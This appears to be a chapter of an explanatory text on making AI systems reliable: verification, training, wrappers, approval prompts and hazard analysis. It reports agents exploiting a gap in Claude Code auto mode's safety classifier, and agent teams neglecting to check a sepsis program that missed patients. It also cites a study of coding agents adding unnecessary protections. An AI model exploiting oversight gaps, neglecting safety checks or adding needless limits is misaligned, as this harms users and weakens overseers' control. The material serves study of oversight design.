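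Formal verification is feasible for conventional programs of moderate size. In 2009, researchers completed a proof of about 200,000 lines for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Researchers at the University of Utah independently tested another verified program, the C compiler CompCert, by running random programs through it for about six years of processor time. They found no errors in the parts the proof covered, but they found errors in every other compiler they tested.

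AI can now write many machine-checked proofs, which reduces the work of verification, but people still have to decide what to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that proving code correct can be exact in principle, but judging whether the requirements make the system safe can't. Many disasters come from unexpected interactions between parts that each meet their own requirements. The document index that gave users irrelevant answers for nine days is a small example, since no single part had stopped working.

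Neural networks are much harder to verify. Tools can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. The simplest method calculates the smallest and largest possible value of each unit in turn, but the ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each output x, and the final unit subtracts one from the other. The final output is always 0, but tracking only the ranges gives a range of −1 to 1.

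An exact method has to account for how the units are related. In a common design, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools can rule out most combinations for small networks, but language models have billions of adjustable numbers. Even with unlimited computing power, verification would require a specification, and nobody has a formula for which pictures contain a pedestrian or which e-mails are misleading.

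Verifying a wrapper avoids both difficulties if its rule is as simple as the payment cap, whose proof takes only a few lines. For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separating the parts that prevent disasters from the rest of a system and keeping them small. Verifying the component is still better where possible, because it ensures that answers are correct rather than just keeping wrong ones within limits.

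### Training the component to behave

Developers can instead train a model on examples of good and bad behaviour, adjusting its internal numbers to make good behaviour more likely. Training can deal with failures that no simple rule describes. For example, an assistant trained to recognise forged invoices may question one that is well below the payment cap.

Training can have a large effect on how well a model resists prompt injection. In Trajectory Labs' tests, almost no prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, even without a wrapper, while far more succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Training is probably a major reason for the difference.

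Agarwal and Jain's results allow a rough comparison between using a stronger model and adding a wrapper. The table gives the share of all 87 tasks that each model completed on both attempts:

| Model | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Luna | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| Terra | 55.2% | 60.9% |
| Sol | 64.4% | 73.6% |

Switching from Terra to Sol raised reliability by 9.2 percentage points, and adding rules to Terra raised it by 5.7. Doing both raised it by 18.4, although Sol's rules were somewhat different. On the 14 tasks that Terra's rules covered, Terra with rules did slightly better than Sol without them, at about half the cost. The individual differences are uncertain, but they suggest that rules work best on known mistakes and a better model helps more widely.

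Training doesn't guarantee that any particular action will be right. If it cuts the assistant's rate of wrong payments from 5 to 1 per cent, the firm can expect 10 wrong payments in 1,000 instead of 50, but one of those 10 could still empty the account. Retraining can also change behaviour that was fine before, so developers have to test the model again.

### Trusting the guard or the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call the preference for guards the dependability perspective. On this view, engineers should trust an AI component as little as possible and put simpler, well-understood systems around it. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to make the component itself reliable enough through training, testing and internal restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability because nobody understands the inner workings of a learned model well enough to justify claiming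 that it will fail less than once in a billion hours.

The case for trustworthiness is that nobody can write down a check for many wanted behaviours, such as summarising fairly or replying kindly to an upset customer. The rules that Hong and colleagues could turn into ordinary code came mostly from agents with narrow jobs. A guard for kindness or fairness would have to be another learned model, so the firm would again be relying on training.

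Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards often need machine learning, for example to recognise other vehicles. They therefore treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and propose layers of guards. Each guard that uses AI has a simpler guard of its own, and the last guard is conventional software that engineers can verify.

This works if a simple program can detect the worst outcome. The invoice firm can rely on training for polite e-mails and sensible questions about odd invoices, and on a verified gate to limit its losses. An assistant that summarises medical records has no equivalent of the payment cap, because its most dangerous mistake may be a missing sentence. Its developers have to rely mainly on training and human review, and they can't honestly promise the reliability of an aircraft.

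### Six methods compared

| Method | What the designer must know about the component | What must be independent | Failures covered | What is lost when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping | Which behaviour is unacceptable and where to intercept it | The wrapper's code and records, which the component must not be able to change or bypass | Violations that the monitor can recognise in time | The blocked or altered action, which may have been a good one |
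| Voting | How to compare answers | The mistakes of the different versions | Mistakes that most versions don't share | The minority's answer, even if it was right |
| Restart and rollback | Which data to keep and which actions are safe to repeat | The saved data, which the fault must not have corrupted | Crashes, leaks and rare timing faults; repeatable faults only with a different backup program | Time and unsaved work |
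| Isolation | What access the component needs | Memory, passwords and shared resources | Damage to other parts of the system | The forbidden access, and often the component's service until it restarts |
| Verification | The code, an exact specification and the conditions of use | The proof checker, which must not accept a step just because the developers believe it | Every departure from the specification, if the assumptions hold | Nothing at run time, since the work comes before use |
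| Training | Examples of good and bad behaviour | The test cases, which must not be among the training examples | Failures similar to those in training, and some others | Possibly some behaviour that was good before |

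## How wrapping can make a system worse

A wrapper can make a system worse even if it works as intended. It can hide a growing fault by repairing the errors that the fault causes, and people who rely on the wrapper may become less careful. It may also have faults of its own, interfere with another wrapper, or stop something that needs to keep running.

### Repairs that hide a growing fault

Rinard gives the example of a failing hard disk. When a read fails, the disk tries again until it gets the data, and it doesn't report the retries to the program reading it. The computer may slow down, but its users don't know why, so they don't replace the disk. Eventually the disk gets so bad that retrying no longer works. Without the retries, the first failed read would have alerted the users.

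Suppose the disk makes up to five attempts at each read, and each attempt fails independently of the others:

| Chance that one attempt fails | Extra attempts per 1,000 reads | Reads that fail completely |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 111 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 938 | 1 in 32 |
| 80% | 2,362 | 1 in 3 |

If a wrapper retries failed calls, users still almost never see an error when the failure rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, but the number of retries grows elevenfold. Only someone who checks the log would notice the increase.

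Rinard's method includes logging every repair, but he doubts that this is enough, because it takes discipline to act on a warning about something that still works. Disks typically log these errors, but many users never look at the logs. Logging is uncommon among people who supervise AI agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20 per cent said they logged or audited what the agents did.

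A wrapper is safer if its repair count triggers a response. Erlang's supervisors and Claude Code's auto mode both stop retrying after a set number of failures and escalate the problem. Likewise, once retries pass 50 per 1,000 reads, a computer could alert the person who replaces its disks. Rinard also suggests that a wrapper could remove code that keeps causing violations, though the system would lose whatever that code did.

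### Less care from developers

Developers who know that a wrapper will catch their errors may make more of them. Rinard compares this to the bystander effect. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané reported that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they believed others were present. Developers might similarly leave errors to the wrapper.

Lean production, a manufacturing method, does the opposite of wrapping by making each error more disruptive, so that workers notice it and fix the cause at once. For example, a factory that keeps few spare parts soon has to stop if a batch is faulty. Rinard concedes that the best way to get reliable software may be to make each developer solely responsible for one part and let errors have serious consequences, in which case wrappers would do harm. Developers might also put in only enough effort to make the whole system acceptable,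 and then a wrapper would add complexity but not reliability.

The evidence since then is indirect, and some of it comes from code review, in which developers check each other's changes before they take effect. At Meta, a developer could ask a whole team for a review, and each member could assume that somebody else would do it. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), this bystander effect largely disappeared when Meta's software also picked one person at random from the three most suitable reviewers. But *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), a study of over 66,000 changes to the Firefox browser, found that requests to groups were associated with better reviews and no noticeable delay. The groups may not have caused the better reviews, but sharing responsibility evidently doesn't always weaken a check.

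*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) is closer to Rinard's worry because it concerns the people who produce the code. It found that developers who use AI assistants shift their thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. During review, security competes with deadlines, and developers consider it less consistently. An AI assistant isn't a wrapper, though, so the study doesn't show that wrappers have this effect.

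Learned controllers can also come to depend on a wrapper. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller trained behind a safety filter may perform badly without one. In experiments with a similar wrapper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that controllers trained with it still did better after it was removed than controllers that had never had it, but some violations returned even when the researchers phased the wrapper out.

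If the filter stays on, this dependence matters much less. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) finds that such a controller also learns to avoid needless overrides, because training exposes it to their consequences. Developers usually don't experience the consequences of a wrapper's repairs, but they would have more reason to prevent repairs if they had to investigate each logged one in their own code.

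### Agents that leave safety to the team

AI agents can also leave problems for one another to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager gave each of eight coders one part of a program to write.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both targets, so they had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

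With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so a team's results on one task are a poor guide to its behavior on another. The study builds on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found across 12 tasks that teams did better on business goals and worse on ethical ones.

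Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to read the agents' records and found that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16 per cent on the news task. Diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others, therefore explains the sepsis result well but the news result poorly.

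The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (may be chance) | 4.3 |
| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (may be chance) |
| Write a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
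| Name a safety lead and write a safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the finished program had to achieve. Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

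The coders mostly kept to their assigned parts, which is often what a user wants from an agent, so this isn't quite the loss of motivation Rinard feared. The study also covered only Anthropic's models. Still, it suggests that a firm should give one agent both the job of checking the whole result and the power to correct it.

### People who approve without looking

In many systems, the last layer is a person who must approve risky actions. The paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. It was 70 per cent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43 per cent among the others, and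 heavier use of agents didn't explain the difference. The sample wasn't representative, but it gives little reason to expect careful or well-informed people to read every request.

Approval prompts can fail because users get too many of them. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

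People do reject some requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also show the user the whole task at once.

Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something:

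| | Approved each action | Set rules first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 67% |

The people who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions overall, yet they felt just as much in control. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Setting rules may have made them less wary, but several other differences between the two designs could also explain the result, and Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment.

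*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing people the combined consequence of an action and the ones before it. For example, the purchasing agent broke a $250 daily limit with three purchases of $90. The third purchase looks harmless if the prompt shows only "$90", but people can see the problem if it reads "this brings today's total to $270".

### Faults and conflicts in the wrapper

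Every check is more code to write, test and maintain. AI coding agents may be adding to this work. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tested eight models on 200 pairs of programming tasks and found that unnecessary protection against risks was widespread and harmful to developers. More capable models were not reliably better at avoiding it.

Checks also take time, which tempts designers to make exceptions. Anthropic exempted edits inside a user's project from auto mode's classifier so that routine work wouldn't have to wait. Ji and colleagues later found agents using the gap this created.

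Two wrappers that each work as designed can still conflict. Claude Code's users can write rules that approve certain commands automatically, and these rules normally take effect before auto mode's classifier runs. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow any Python program. If these broad rules had stayed active, the most dangerous commands could have skipped the classifier. Auto mode therefore disables broad rules, but Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to disable will inevitably be incomplete.

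A guardrail's response can also be dangerous. If auto mode blocks an agent repeatedly and no user is there to take over, auto mode ends the program. An agent halfway through moving a firm's records to a new database could leave them split between the two databases. Rinard describes a similar problem in computer memory. A computer that detects a damaged value it can't correct usually halts, although many such errors would have had little effect. Adding the check can therefore make the computer less reliable.

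Even a brief interruption can be dangerous when people depend on the component from moment to moment. When an Airbus A300 stalled in 1997, its monitoring software blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. Designers therefore have to test how a monitor responds to a fault as thoroughly as how it detects one, in every state where it might act.

### From guardrails to hazards

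The word "guardrail" may encourage people to expect too much. A road barrier protects drivers who have never thought about it, although it can fail if a vehicle is too heavy or too fast. The University of York suggested that the concept might be too simple when it announced the white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024), and it looked to safety engineering for more specific ways to control AI's risks. Safety engineers usually start by identifying the hazards in a particular use of a system, then assign a control to each one.

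For the firm whose AI assistant pays invoices, part of such an analysis might look like this:

| Hazard | Control | What could defeat the control |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier receives more than the firm can afford to lose | The cap on payments | A supplier with two bank accounts |
| The assistant pays a forged invoice below the cap | An employee phones the supplier before the first payment to a new account | The employee approves the payment without phoning |
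| The gate breaks down and an urgent bill goes unpaid | Two managers can pay it by hand | Neither manager has practised doing so |
| The gate keeps blocking duplicates caused by the same fault | A named employee must investigate after five in a day | The employee is away and has no deputy |

The last two hazards exist only because the firm installed a gate. A designer who began with a list of available guardrails could easily overlook them, and would have no particular reason to add the phone call, which isn't software. The method still depends on somebody thinking of each hazard, so the firm has to revise the table when the assistant gets a new tool or an incident reveals a hazard nobody had listed.
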